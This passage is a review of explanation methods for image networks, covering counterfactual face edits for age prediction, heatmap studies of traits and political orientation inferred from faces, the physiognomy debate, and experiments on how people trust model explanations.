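In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) also replace inspection by eye. They analyse heatmaps automatically across a whole dataset. They point out that networks can tell a person's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't identify the features involved, so looking at heatmaps one by one may never reveal the shortcut. Their method returns candidate regions, which still need testing.

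### Editing a face until the predicted age changes

A counterfactual image shows what a face would have to look like for the network to return a different age. Ha and Bender made such images for a network trained on more than 500,000 photographs. For a reference value $\tilde{y}$, such as 80 years, they searched for an edited photograph $x'$ that minimises

$$\big(f(x') - \tilde{y}\big)^2,$$

and stopped once the prediction was within 0.05 of the target. They had rescaled ages to run from 0 to 1, so this is a tolerance of five years if 1 stands for 100. The target was 80 for faces labelled young and 10 for faces labelled old.

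If the search could change pixels freely, it would tend to find faint noise that changes the prediction but means nothing to a person. Ha and Bender used diffusion models to keep the pictures realistic. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is a photograph, $\epsilon$ is random noise and a smaller $\alpha_t$ means more noise. After training, it can turn a noisy picture into a realistic one.

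The pixel-space method adapts ACE, an existing method for classifiers. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, removes it with the diffusion model and runs the age network on the result. It then uses the gradient to change each pixel slightly to bring the prediction closer to the target, and repeats these steps. Adding and removing noise filters out patterns that don't belong in a photograph. Finally, it keeps only the areas that changed most and restores the rest of the original photograph.

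The latent-space method uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits a photograph into two parts. One is a short list of numbers, $z$, that describes high-level content such as the shape of the face. The other, $x_T$, looks like noise and contains the fine detail. The search changes only the list, and a penalty discourages unnecessary changes:

$$\min_{z'} \; \big(f(\mathrm{Dec}(z', x_T)) - \tilde{y}\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert z' - z \rVert_1$$

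Dec is the autoencoder's decoder, which turns the two codes back into a picture, and $\lambda$ is 0.00001. Without the penalty, the edits were aggressive and sometimes made no visual sense.

| Measure | Pixel space | Latent space | ACE, for a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the age network and a second network (lower is better) | 0.260 | 0.184 | – |
| Distance from real photographs, FID (lower is better) | 30.9 | 26.7 | 1.45 |
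| Edited face still matches the original person | 93.1% | 80.1% | 99.6% |
| Facial attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 | 3.20 |

The pixel-space method mostly changed texture, adding wrinkles or smoothing the skin. The latent-space method also changed the shape of the face, the colour of the teeth and accessories. It preserved the person's identity less well, but this may not be a fault when the aim is to make someone look fifty years older, since real ageing changes a face a great deal.

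### From added glasses to a measured effect

When the latent-space method made young people look old, it often added glasses. Ha and Bender suspected that the age network treated glasses as a sign of age. The counterfactuals alone could not confirm this, because the method also changed many other features.

They therefore tested the effect of glasses separately. In several photographs, they masked the area around the eyes with a commercial image editor and prompted it for "a person wearing glasses". They then compared the network's predictions before and after the edit. The predicted age rose for every face, by about five to eleven years, with an average of seven. The effect seemed stronger for men's faces, which may reflect a bias in the training photographs.

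This is the average change $\Delta$ from the start of the section, measured in years on the network itself. The test's one gap is that the editor redraws everything inside the mask, so it may also have altered the skin around the eyes. Ha and Bender could have measured this effect by having the editor redraw the same area without adding glasses. They could also have removed glasses from people who wear them.

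Whether glasses are a shortcut is debatable. Many people need reading glasses as they get older, so glasses are real evidence about age, though a network that relies on them will overestimate the age of a teenager who wears them. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a feature is spurious takes expertise in the subject.

A heatmap would have been much less likely to suggest the hypothesis. It can't mark glasses if the person in the photograph isn't wearing any, and if they are, a red patch around the eyes doesn't show whether the network responded to the glasses or to the skin around them.

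Unlike counterfactuals, heatmaps can divide a prediction into amounts. A counterfactual that raises a face's predicted age from 25 to 80 may add glasses, wrinkles and thinner lips together, without showing how many of the 55 years each accounts for. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, suggest combining the two by using counterfactuals as reference points for attribution. For example, if the baseline were the same face without glasses, and adding them raised the prediction from 45 to 52, the integrated gradients scores would add up to seven years, and most of that should be on the glasses. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, instead accompany each counterfactual with scores for how much its features changed.

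Ha and Bender also drew heatmaps of the difference between each original image and its counterfactual. These look like attribution maps, but red marks pixels that became brighter and blue marks pixels that became darker, so the colours don't show whether a change raised the predicted age.

Ha and Bender made a series of these images for one face with a predicted age of 20. To raise the prediction to 40, the latent-space method mainly added an earring. For 60 it also changed the jaw and removed some hair, and for 80 it thinned the lips and eyebrows. The earring may be another shortcut, but they did not test it separately as they did the glasses.

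### Changes that come from the image generator

The image generator's own training data can affect the edits. Suppose the predicted age is $40 + 10w$, where $w$ measures wrinkles, and glasses have no effect. If wrinkles and glasses usually occur together in the generator's training photographs, an edit that raises $w$ from 0 to 4 may also add glasses. The predicted age rises to 80 as intended, but someone looking at the counterfactual could wrongly conclude that the age network relies on glasses.

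*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty, because an edit may reflect the model's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about images, or side effects of the search. This is why the separate glasses test was necessary. It used a different generator and changed little else.

Ha and Bender's own results include image changes that were not needed for the age network to predict the target age. When the network already predicted the target of 20, the pixel-space method still altered the picture slightly because it always runs its final repair step. With a target of 10, the latent-space method darkened the whole image. Ha and Bender also tested both methods on synthetic pictures where the task was to predict how red a small square was. The latent-space method changed the irrelevant background almost three times as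 much as the pixel-space method (0.032 against 0.012), and in one example it moved the square.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to avoid such mixtures by changing one learned feature at a time. They count an edit as evidence only if it changes the real classifier's decision and a check of the edited image confirms that the intended feature changed. On a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, this method revealed a previously unreported shortcut, a central view down a receding railway track. Retraining with the edited images raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%.

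This is better evidence than any of the heatmap experiments above that explanations can uncover unknown shortcuts, although the first author still had to judge which features were spurious. For a network that predicts age, the same procedure could rank features by how many years each adds to the prediction.

A single counterfactual also shows only one way to reach the target. The network may rely on glasses even if the edited face has none, because the search could have reached 80 with wrinkles alone. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues address this by generating further counterfactuals that cannot repeat earlier changes.

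### Adversarial changes and the second model

An adversarial change to an image is barely visible to a person but greatly alters the prediction. This is possible because a network has so many inputs. Suppose a network that predicts age has 120,000 inputs, and taking any one of them from black to white changes the prediction by only 0.01 years. Shifting every input by 2 of the 255 brightness steps, each in the direction that raises the prediction, would add about nine years without a noticeable change to the photograph.

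Diffusion models filter out much of this noise, but a realistic picture can still exploit a quirk of one network. Ha and Bender checked for this with an "oracle", a second age network with the same design as the original but different weights. If an edit makes a face look older in ways that networks generally recognise, both networks' predictions should rise. If it exploits a quirk of the original, the oracle's prediction should barely change.

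The predictions of the original network and the oracle differed by an average of 0.260 for the pixel-space method and 0.184 for the latent-space method. If 1 stands for 100 years, the gaps are 26 and 18 years. Ordinary disagreement between the networks probably explains only part of these gaps. Ha and Bender put the typical error of such networks at around 0.05, and two networks that are each off by 0.05 on average can differ by at most 0.10 on average. Errors may be larger for edited faces at extreme ages, but the gaps still suggest that many of the edits, especially the pixel-space ones, were partly adversarial.

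Bender and colleagues used a similar check for classifiers in their 2025 paper. They trained a copy to imitate the original classifier, starting from different random weights, and measured how many successful counterfactuals also changed the copy's decision. For a classifier of smiling faces, three diffusion-based methods became much less reliable when the researchers planted a shortcut, a copyright tag correlated with smiling. The share of counterfactuals that passed fell from 98% to 55.9% for ACE, and from 91% to 12.4% and from 78% to 14.8% for the other two. It rose from 92.6% to 100% for the researchers' own method, which searches with a smoother copy of the classifier.

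An independently trained oracle and an imitation can give different results. If the original age network relies on the eyes and the oracle on the mouth, a faithful counterfactual that changes only the eyes will fail the oracle's test. An imitation avoids this problem to the extent that it uses the same features as the original.

Agreement between two networks isn't proof either, because some adversarial changes work on several networks at once, especially networks with shared layers. Ha and Bender retrained every layer of their oracle to reduce this risk. An oracle trained on similar photographs would also probably share the original network's response to glasses, so a counterfactual with added glasses would pass the check. That is the right result for someone who wants to know what the network uses, but it would not show that glasses are a poor reason to predict that a person is old.

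## What do heatmaps show about traits inferred from faces?

Researchers have also trained networks to predict how trustworthy, extraverted or conservative people are from photographs of their faces, and used heatmaps to look for the features behind the predictions. Most of these networks learned from other people's impressions of the people pictured. Studies of political orientation have instead used the party a candidate ran for or people's own answers about their politics, so researchers can at least compare the predictions with information about the person.

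### Ratings from strangers

McCurrie, Beletti and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting First Impressions with Deep Learning*, trained networks on greyscale photographs from a set of 6,300 faces. Visitors to TestMyBrain.org, a website where people take psychological tests, rated the faces from 1 to 7 for trustworthiness, dominance, IQ or age. Each face had about 32 ratings for trustworthiness and for dominance, and about 16 for IQ and for age. The networks had to predict the average rating, not anyone's real IQ or age, because the researchers wanted to model impressions.

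On 630 test faces, the networks accounted for 72% of the variation in rated age, 46% for dominance, 38% for trustworthiness and 24% for IQ. They could have predicted more of the variation, at least for trustworthiness and dominance, because the average ratings from two separate groups of 943 people agreed closely ($R^2$ of 0.93 and 0.88). But the trustworthiness network predicts an average that many raters did not share, because the scores different people gave the same face varied about twice as much as the average scores of different faces (standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1).

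*Learning to see people like people* (2017) covered 40 social traits and found that models predicted ratings better for traits on which raters agreed more. When raters agree, their average rating is less noisy and so easier to predict, whether or not the rating is right about the person.

McCurrie and colleagues made their heatmaps by moving a grey box over each face, repeating this with smaller boxes, and recording the absolute change in the score. They averaged the maps of 100 faces for each trait. The maps for trustworthiness and dominance were both strong around the mouth and chin and roughly marked the middle of the brows. Earlier psychology experiments had found that the mouth and a lowered brow affect how dominant a face seems, and McCurrie and colleagues took the match as a sign that their networks use the same parts of the face as people do.

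This argument relies on plausibility. The psychologists changed an expression and measured its effect on people, whereas the maps show how a network's output changes when a box hides part of a face. Both results can involve the mouth but depend on different features of it.

Two of the paper's demonstrations are more informative about the scores than the heatmaps are. The networks gave similar scores to Julian Assange and Benedict Cumberbatch, who played him in a film. On video, the scores changed as people moved their heads and changed expression. A person's trustworthiness doesn't change from one frame to the next, so the networks must respond to momentary appearance.

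### Personality scores from video blogs

In *Interpreting CNN Models for Apparent Personality Trait Regression*, Ventura, Masip and Lapedriza (2017) used First Impressions, a set of 10,000 fifteen-second clips from over 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Paid online workers had rated the speakers on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Their network predicted all five ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

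Ventura and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 0.912 when given only cropped faces. Accuracy here means 1 minus the average absolute error, not the share of correct answers. Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Background Hardly Matters* that always guessing the average rating gives an error of about 0.12, or an accuracy of 0.88. The network's error of 0.088 is about a quarter lower. Ventura and colleagues also trained a simple linear model on 17 facial muscle movements and took its accuracy of 0.886, barely better than guessing the average, as evidence that expressions influence the ratings.

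The test was also too easy. In the dataset's original split, 83% of the test clips came from the same videos as training clips, so a network could score well by recognising a person or room from the training clips.

Ventura and colleagues made their maps with class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that takes its weights directly from the network's last layer. They drew maps for the 50 images with the highest predicted score on each trait. On whole video frames, an average of 76% of the most strongly highlighted area lay inside the box around the face. When they retrained the network on cropped faces, the maps centred on the eyes and mouth, and Ventura and colleagues saw no significant differences between the five traits.

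Ras and colleagues tested the role of the background without heatmaps. They split the data again so that no video supplied both training and test clips, and trained each of three networks separately on the face alone, the background alone, both together and the whole frame. In all three networks, predictions from the face correlated significantly better with the ratings than those from the background. Adding the background to the face lowered the correlation in every network, significantly in two. The background alone still predicted the ratings to some extent, perhaps because it could include the person's clothes and body.

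This is good evidence that most of the usable information in these frames is in the face. It doesn't show what a network trained on whole frames uses, since each network in the comparison learned from different input.

Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Apparent Personality Analysis with Deep Residual Networks*, did find differences between traits on the same dataset. Their network also used the clips' sound. They covered one region at a time (background, hair, skin, eyes, nose or mouth) in every test clip and recorded whether each score rose or fell on average. For example, covering the background raised extraversion scores and lowered conscientiousness scores, while covering the skin lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness scores.

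The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A region can matter for two traits in opposite directions, and a map that shows only the location of the strongest response would look the same for both. The differences may also be small. Güçlütürk and colleagues tested for significance across about 2,000 clips, enough to detect a tiny average change, and their t-values depend on the number of clips as well as the size of the change. They also used the original split.

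Their average faces suggest another reason why maps for different traits look alike. For each trait, they separately averaged the faces from the 100 clips with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest. The high-scoring average was always brighter and more colourful, with a more positive expression. The high averages also tended to look female and the low ones male. The workers may have made roughly one favourable or unfavourable judgement of each person and recorded it five times. If so, even accurate maps of a perfect network would be similar for all five traits.

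Ras and colleagues note that the dataset scores neuroticism in reverse, so the high scores that went with cheerful faces indicate calm people. Anyone who didn't know this would read a neuroticism heatmap backwards.

### Sixteen personality types

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026) applied newer methods to the Myers–Briggs types in *Knowing You at First Glance*. This popular scheme sorts people into 16 types using four either-or preferences, such as thinking or feeling. The labels came from Personality Database, a website where users vote on other people's types, and the more than 600,000 photographs came from four existing face datasets. Users voted on the person, not these photographs, so their votes may reflect what they knew from films or interviews.

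The network, a classifier, chose the most popular type for 26% of 216 people who were not in the training data, compared with 19 to 22% for other networks and 6% for random guessing. It was right about the four separate preferences 71% of the time on average, but some labels are much more common than others, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. For sensing versus intuition, the network was right about 166 people. The published F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for one of the two labels, implies that 151 of those 166 had the more common label. Giving everyone that label would have been right at least 70% of the time, compared with 77% for the network. The network still ranked people better than chance, with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

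Chen and colleagues made average maps for each side of each preference with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that also keeps only positive values. Most pairs of maps had a correlation above 0.90, and even the least similar pair, thinking and feeling, reached 0.84. All the maps were concentrated on the eyes, nose and mouth.

That number reflects the method more than it reflects faces. The probabilities of "thinking" and "feeling" add to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Signed maps of the two probabilities for any one photograph would therefore be exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. The method keeps only positive values and explains each label's score separately, so it can make evidence for opposite conclusions look almost the same. Chen and colleagues say their maps describe how the network organises visual cues and don't imply any real link between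 faces and personality.

### Political orientation

Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, studied candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections. Their abstract gives the sample as 3,323 people and their methods section as 3,288. They labelled each candidate left-wing or right-wing by party and trained separate classifiers for men and women, using VGG-16 as the backbone. They converted the photographs to greyscale because Danish parties have colours. Both classifiers were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy on members of the Danish parliament was 61% for women and 57% for men.

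Grad-CAM heatmaps were useful for examining the first classifier for men because they highlighted areas outside the face, especially around shirt collars. When the researchers cropped the men's photographs more tightly and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell from 65% to 61%. A bright area on a collar is easy to interpret because a collar is not part of the face. The four-point drop is a rougher measure of the collars' effect, since the tighter crop also removed everything else around the face. The test set contained fewer than 500 men, so some of the drop could also be due to chance.

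For women, the maps highlighted the eyes and mouth, and here the researchers could not say why. To look for an explanation, they measured facial features separately and correlated them with the classifier's predictions. Faces that looked happier got more right-wing predictions, with correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women. More attractive women also got slightly more right-wing predictions (0.11). The masculinity of men's faces did not correlate with the predictions. Happiness mattered about equally for both sexes, so although a smile shows in the eyes and mouth, it doesn't explain why those areas stood out in the women's maps. The largest of these correlations accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the predictions.

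Campaign photographs also show how politicians choose to present themselves. In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) tried to remove self-presentation by analysing laboratory photographs of 591 people recruited at a private American university. Participants wore a black T-shirt, took off jewellery and make-up, shaved off any facial hair, pulled back their hair and kept a neutral expression. The researchers combined each participant's answers to five questions about their politics into one score.

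A face recognition network turned each photograph into 256 numbers, and a linear regression predicted the political score from them. The researchers had first removed the part of the score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. They tested the regression on each person after fitting it to everyone else, and its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.22. A version fitted only to the white participants also predicted the party side of 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, with a correlation of 0.13.

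The paper reports that human raters did about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. This is the highest of 15 results, one for each number of raters per photograph, and it comes from the 145 photographs with at least 11 ratings. The correlation was only 0.02 with either one rater or 13, though just 59 photographs were left at 13. The algorithm's result is much more reliable because it uses all 591 people.

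To make the heatmap, the researchers divided each photograph into 1,024 squares. They covered one square at a time in every photograph, reran the prediction procedure and averaged the absolute changes in the predictions. The map highlighted the groove above the upper lip, the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Hair and background had almost no effect, which supports the claim that the photographs were well controlled.

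When Kosinski and colleagues measured faces directly, the only clear difference was outside the area the heatmap highlighted. Among the 436 white participants, liberals tended to have smaller lower faces (a correlation of −0.14). Skin colour, eye colour and traces of expression did not predict political orientation. Lower-face size predicted it with a correlation of only 0.11, and adding it to the network's predictions did not improve them. Lower-face size explains only a small part of what the network found.

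### How little the prediction says about a person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a linear prediction accounts for:

$$r^2 = 0.22^2 = 0.048$$

The face therefore accounts for about 5% of the differences in political orientation among these participants. The paper's error figures are consistent with this. Guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 1 standard deviation, and the face model's typical error was 0.976 standard deviations, which leaves $0.976^2$, or about 95%, of the variation unexplained. Given the uncertainty in the correlation (0.15 to 0.30), the face's share is between about 2% and 9%. For the politicians it is under 2%.

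If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 would let the model pick the more liberal of two people 57% of the time. The Danish result is about equally weak, because 61% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 if the left and right groups are the same size and errors are equally common in both.

A heatmap can only divide the model's prediction among parts of the image. If a perfectly faithful map attributes most of someone's above-average liberal rating to the eyebrows, it accurately explains the prediction, but the prediction is still a weak guess about that person. The effects are also tiny. Covering the most influential square changed the prediction by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. A rise of one standard deviation in the prediction goes with a rise of only about 0.22 standard deviations in actual political orientation, so that change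 corresponds to about 0.02 standard deviations of orientation.

Kosinski and colleagues compare their result with how well job interviews predict success at work (0.20) and argue, correctly, that weak predictions can matter when applied to many people. If a campaign used the model to select the tenth of a population that looked most liberal, they would be about 0.39 standard deviations more liberal than average. That could make advertising more efficient, though the campaign would still be wrong about many individuals.

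### From "the model uses the mouth" to "the trait shows in the mouth"

The maps from all these studies have much in common, despite large differences in what the networks predict:

| Study | Label | Earlier training of the network | Sign of the scores | Areas highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCurrie and colleagues | Strangers' ratings | None | Absolute values | Mouth, chin, middle of the brows |
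| Ventura and colleagues | Workers' ratings | Face recognition | Highest values highlighted | Eyes, mouth |
| Güçlütürk and colleagues | Workers' ratings | None | Positive and negative | Different regions for different traits |
| Chen and colleagues | Online votes | Face recognition | Positive only | Eyes, nose, mouth |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Party | Everyday objects | Positive only | Eyes and mouth (women), collars (men, before recropping) |
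| Kosinski and colleagues | Own answers | Face recognition | Absolute values | Eyes, brows, upper lip, corners of the mouth |

It is tempting to conclude that personality and politics show in the eyes and mouth. Several steps in that inference fail.

As with predicted age, a map shows which region matters but not which feature in it. Ventura and colleagues found that some neurons in their network responded specifically to eyes with glasses, so a bright patch over the eyes could mean that glasses make the person look organised. Güçlütürk and colleagues warn that their scores don't show which features of a region matter.

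Most of the maps also lose the direction of the effect. Suppose that a smile of strength $s$ makes a face look more trustworthy and less dominant by the same amount:

$$f_{\text{trust}} = 50 + 20s, \qquad f_{\text{dominance}} = 50 - 20s$$

For a face with $s = 0.5$, covering the mouth lowers the first score by 10 and raises the second by 10. The two maps are identical in absolute value. The maps would be just as similar if the networks responded to two unrelated features of the mouth, so we can learn little about either trait from the overlap between McCurrie and colleagues' maps for trustworthiness and dominance.

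The eyes and mouth might also stand out for almost any trait. They contain most of the contrast in a cropped face, and they change most from one picture to the next. Three of the networks in the table had learned to tell people apart before being trained on a trait, and their features may depend heavily on these areas. The shuffled-label test that Adebayo and colleagues used on classifiers could check this. Researchers would give each face someone else's political score, fit the regression again and draw a new map. If the new map still marked the eyes and mouth, the original would mostly reflect the face recognition network.

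A heatmap can highlight an area that the network needs but that contains no information about the trait. Kosinski and colleagues measured lower-face size as the height of the lower face divided by the distance between the pupils. A network that calculated this ratio would need the eyes to judge scale, so covering them would change its output. The map would mark the eyes even though the difference related to political orientation was in the lower face.

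When the labels are ratings, even a complete and correct heatmap only marks features associated with the raters' impressions. If raters trust people who smile, it marks the mouth whether or not smiling people are more trustworthy. *The Effectiveness of Multi-Label Classification and Multi-Output Regression in Social Trait Recognition*, which itself predicts such ratings, cautions that people can agree strongly about a face without being right about the person's character. The female and smiling averages in First Impressions suggest that the ratings contain stereotypes, and training a network to match the ratings rewards it for reproducing them.

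Self-reported labels remove this last problem but not the others. In his 2021 study of self-chosen profile pictures, Kosinski found that head angle was the most informative cue he could name, distinguishing liberals from conservatives 58% of the time on its own. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly. All the cues he could name together reached 59%, while the face recognition algorithm reached 73% on the same people. The algorithm therefore relied mostly on features he could not name, and a heatmap would not provide names for them.

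Editing the picture is a better way than a heatmap to find out what matters inside a region. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) describes a method that changes the impression a face makes while trying to keep the person recognisable. A viewer can then see whether the mouth widened or the brows dropped, although the image generator may also introduce unrelated changes, as it can when editing age.

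### A privacy warning or a revival of physiognomy?

Physiognomy is the practice of judging character from the face. It goes back to ancient Greece and China and became fashionable in Europe in the late eighteenth century through the writings of Johann Kaspar Lavater, according to *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, a 2025 study of how widely people still believe in it. A century later, officials encouraged British teachers to pick out "feeble-minded" children partly by whether they looked stupid or bright, and Cesare Lombroso studied the faces of criminals.

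Critics see the same practice in current research. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, argue that machine learning brings baseless ideas back into the scientific literature and makes junk science look respectable. They treat the bad science and the social harm as connected. Stark and Hutson, in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, call the revival of physiognomy through computer vision an urgent concern. In 2026, The Skeptic's *Machine learning without critical thinking only encourages tech pseudoscience* blamed researchers who ask what they can do with a new tool before asking whether it suits the problem.

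Researchers who make these predictions often present them as a warning. Kosinski and colleagues say that if fixed facial features reveal political orientation, people have less control over their privacy than previously thought, and governments should consider stricter rules on recording and processing faces. Rasmussen and colleagues add that employers can easily find photographs of applicants, and that some people involved in hiring say they would discriminate by ideology. Knowing which parts of a photograph reveal such information could help people protect themselves.

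The Scientific American essay *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* rejects this defence for an earlier study of sexual orientation that Kosinski co-wrote. It argues that the study showed only that an algorithm, like a person, can recognise openly gay people from pictures they chose to post, and that claiming to have found real differences in facial structure could encourage repressive governments to use such systems.

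Self-presentation, the first part of this objection, can hardly explain the predictions from the laboratory photographs, at least for political orientation, because the people in them had no make-up, jewellery or visible clothes of their own. Another common criticism, that some successes are due to luck, also fits this study poorly. McGill University's science communication office points out that someone who tests 18 personality factors on small sets of photographs will find a few successes by luck. With 18 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 60%. But Kosinski and colleagues predicted a single political score, and their result would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

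The critics have a stronger case about what the correlation means. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that predictions of political and sexual orientation from faces confuse correlation with cause. Kosinski and colleagues do suggest possible causes. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person becomes dominant, genes or hormones may affect both face and outlook, and habits such as smiling or drinking may change the face. They say it would be extraordinary if no such link existed. That may be true, but their experiment does not test any of these explanations, and they acknowledge that some may be wrong or have a negligible effect.

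The adjustment for ethnicity may also have been incomplete, because the researchers recorded only whether three assistants thought a participant looked white. The results were similar among the white participants alone, but white Americans differ in ancestry, region and family income, all of which could be related to both faces and politics. A model that picked up these differences would be using family background rather than a political feature of the face. Comparing brothers or sisters with different politics would be a stronger test.

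The dispute also depends on what the label measures. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022) criticises a study that scored the faces in historical paintings and concluded that trustworthiness had increased over time as societies developed. An algorithm built on modern impressions can at most show that painted faces came to look more trustworthy to modern viewers. Changing fashions in portraits could produce that result even if people had not become more trustworthy.

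Some researchers who predict apparent traits accept this limit and want to use the models to study the people doing the judging. In *Explaining First Impressions*, Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018) say that such a system should help explain why a biased interviewer rejected an applicant because of their face, and should not make such rejections itself. Impressions and hiring judgements were closely connected in the First Impressions data, where the five personality ratings accounted for 91% of the variation in whether workers would invite the person to an interview. Studying the raters is a much more defensible use of the labels, because the labels measure the raters' opinions. A heatmap could suggest where to look for the bias, but researchers would still need to change a smile, a hairstyle or the apparent gender and see whether the ratings changed.

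## What happens when people rely on these explanations?

An applicant or recruiter who sees a heatmap usually can't test whether it is faithful to the model. Researchers have studied how people respond to explanations they can't check, including heatmaps that explain age predictions.

### Heatmaps for predicted ages

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomised trial in which 1,058 paid online workers guessed people's ages from APPA-REAL photographs. Some participants saw only the photograph, while others also saw a network's predicted age, with or without a heatmap.

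Everyone who got a heatmap saw predictions from the same network, and only the maps differed. One group saw integrated gradients maps of that network. Another saw maps of a second network, trained on pictures in which the researchers had made the background's brightness depend on the person's age. A third saw random blobs near the edge of the picture, generated without using the photograph.

| What participants saw | Average error of their guesses (years) | Rating of the explanation (out of 7) |
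|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Predicted age | 8.4 | – |
| Predicted age and its own heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Predicted age and the second network's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Predicted age and a random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Predicted age from "Pat", an AI with a name and a picture | 8.0 | – |
| Range of the network's top three ages | 8.0 | – |

Seeing the network's prediction made people's guesses more accurate, but adding a heatmap made no significant further difference. People guessed as accurately when the network was called Pat, a name that reveals nothing about how it works, as when they saw its real heatmap.

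Chu and colleagues measured trust as the gap between a participant's guess and the predicted age. None of the maps changed this gap significantly, even when the prediction was far off. But the maps could still have a moderate effect. Within the confidence intervals, real maps could bring guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the prediction, and random maps could push them up to 1.48 years further away. Those amounts are 30 to 40% of the typical gap.

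The ratings for random maps may be less alarming than they look, because the question asked both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and some people may have meant only that the map was easy to read. Others noticed the problem but carried on. One wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This did little harm in the trial because the predictions came from the better network, but the same habit would be harmful if the map had revealed a real fault.

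*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies how people judge whether a saliency map matches the relevant parts of an image, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The paper treats this judgement as an important but incomplete part of how people use explanations.

The maps in the trial also showed absolute values, so participants couldn't tell whether the eyes made a person look older or younger. Signed maps with a stated reference age might help more, but the trial did not test them. Another group saw no predictions but was told in a short guide that the network relied mainly on the areas around the eyes and on lines anywhere on the face. Their guesses improved by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 for people who saw predictions. Heatmaps of individual photographs, shown without predictions, had small, non-significant effects.

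### Explanations of unfair models

Two other studies examined whether explanations help people notice discrimination. Both used models that work on tables of personal data, and neither used heatmaps of face images.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) describes a model that uses only race and gender to predict whether people will pass the US bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it predicted a pass for everyone, which would be right 94.8% of the time.

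Eighty-three participants, in three groups, each judged eight candidates. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note about the university where the model was developed. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The extra information was accurate but did not reveal the rule.

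The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the first group and 20.1 for the second. The published test statistics imply that the amount of information accounted for about 14% of the variation in agreement and 11% of the variation in trust.

The effect on perceived fairness was weaker. Ratings differed significantly on only one of four questions about bias and ethics, the one about race, where they averaged 3.9 out of 7 in the first group and 4.8 in the other two (p = 0.035). One significant result out of four is modest evidence. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group raised problems with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups with more information, but nobody fully worked out the rule.

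More information had the opposite effect in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025). The 818 participants judged loan decisions using charts, most of which showed how much each fact about an applicant had influenced the decision. The original model approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

In the first part, 438 people each used one of six existing kinds of chart, including LIME and two based on Shapley values. Those who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28), with comprehension accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust. They seem to have trusted it less because they perceived more bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, these amount to 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point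 of comprehension. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust beyond this.

Three experiments then tested cause and effect. The table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the size and direction of each influence explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
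| Redesign the chart so that bias is less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row is the most troubling because trust rose even though the model was just as biased as before. Personal interest affected trust even more than design did. Participants trusted the model far more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them (*d* = 1.26).

The two studies are consistent if the results depend on whether the information exposes the discrimination. The loan charts listed sex as a separate item with its own score, while the bar exam charts left out how much race and gender had influenced the decision.

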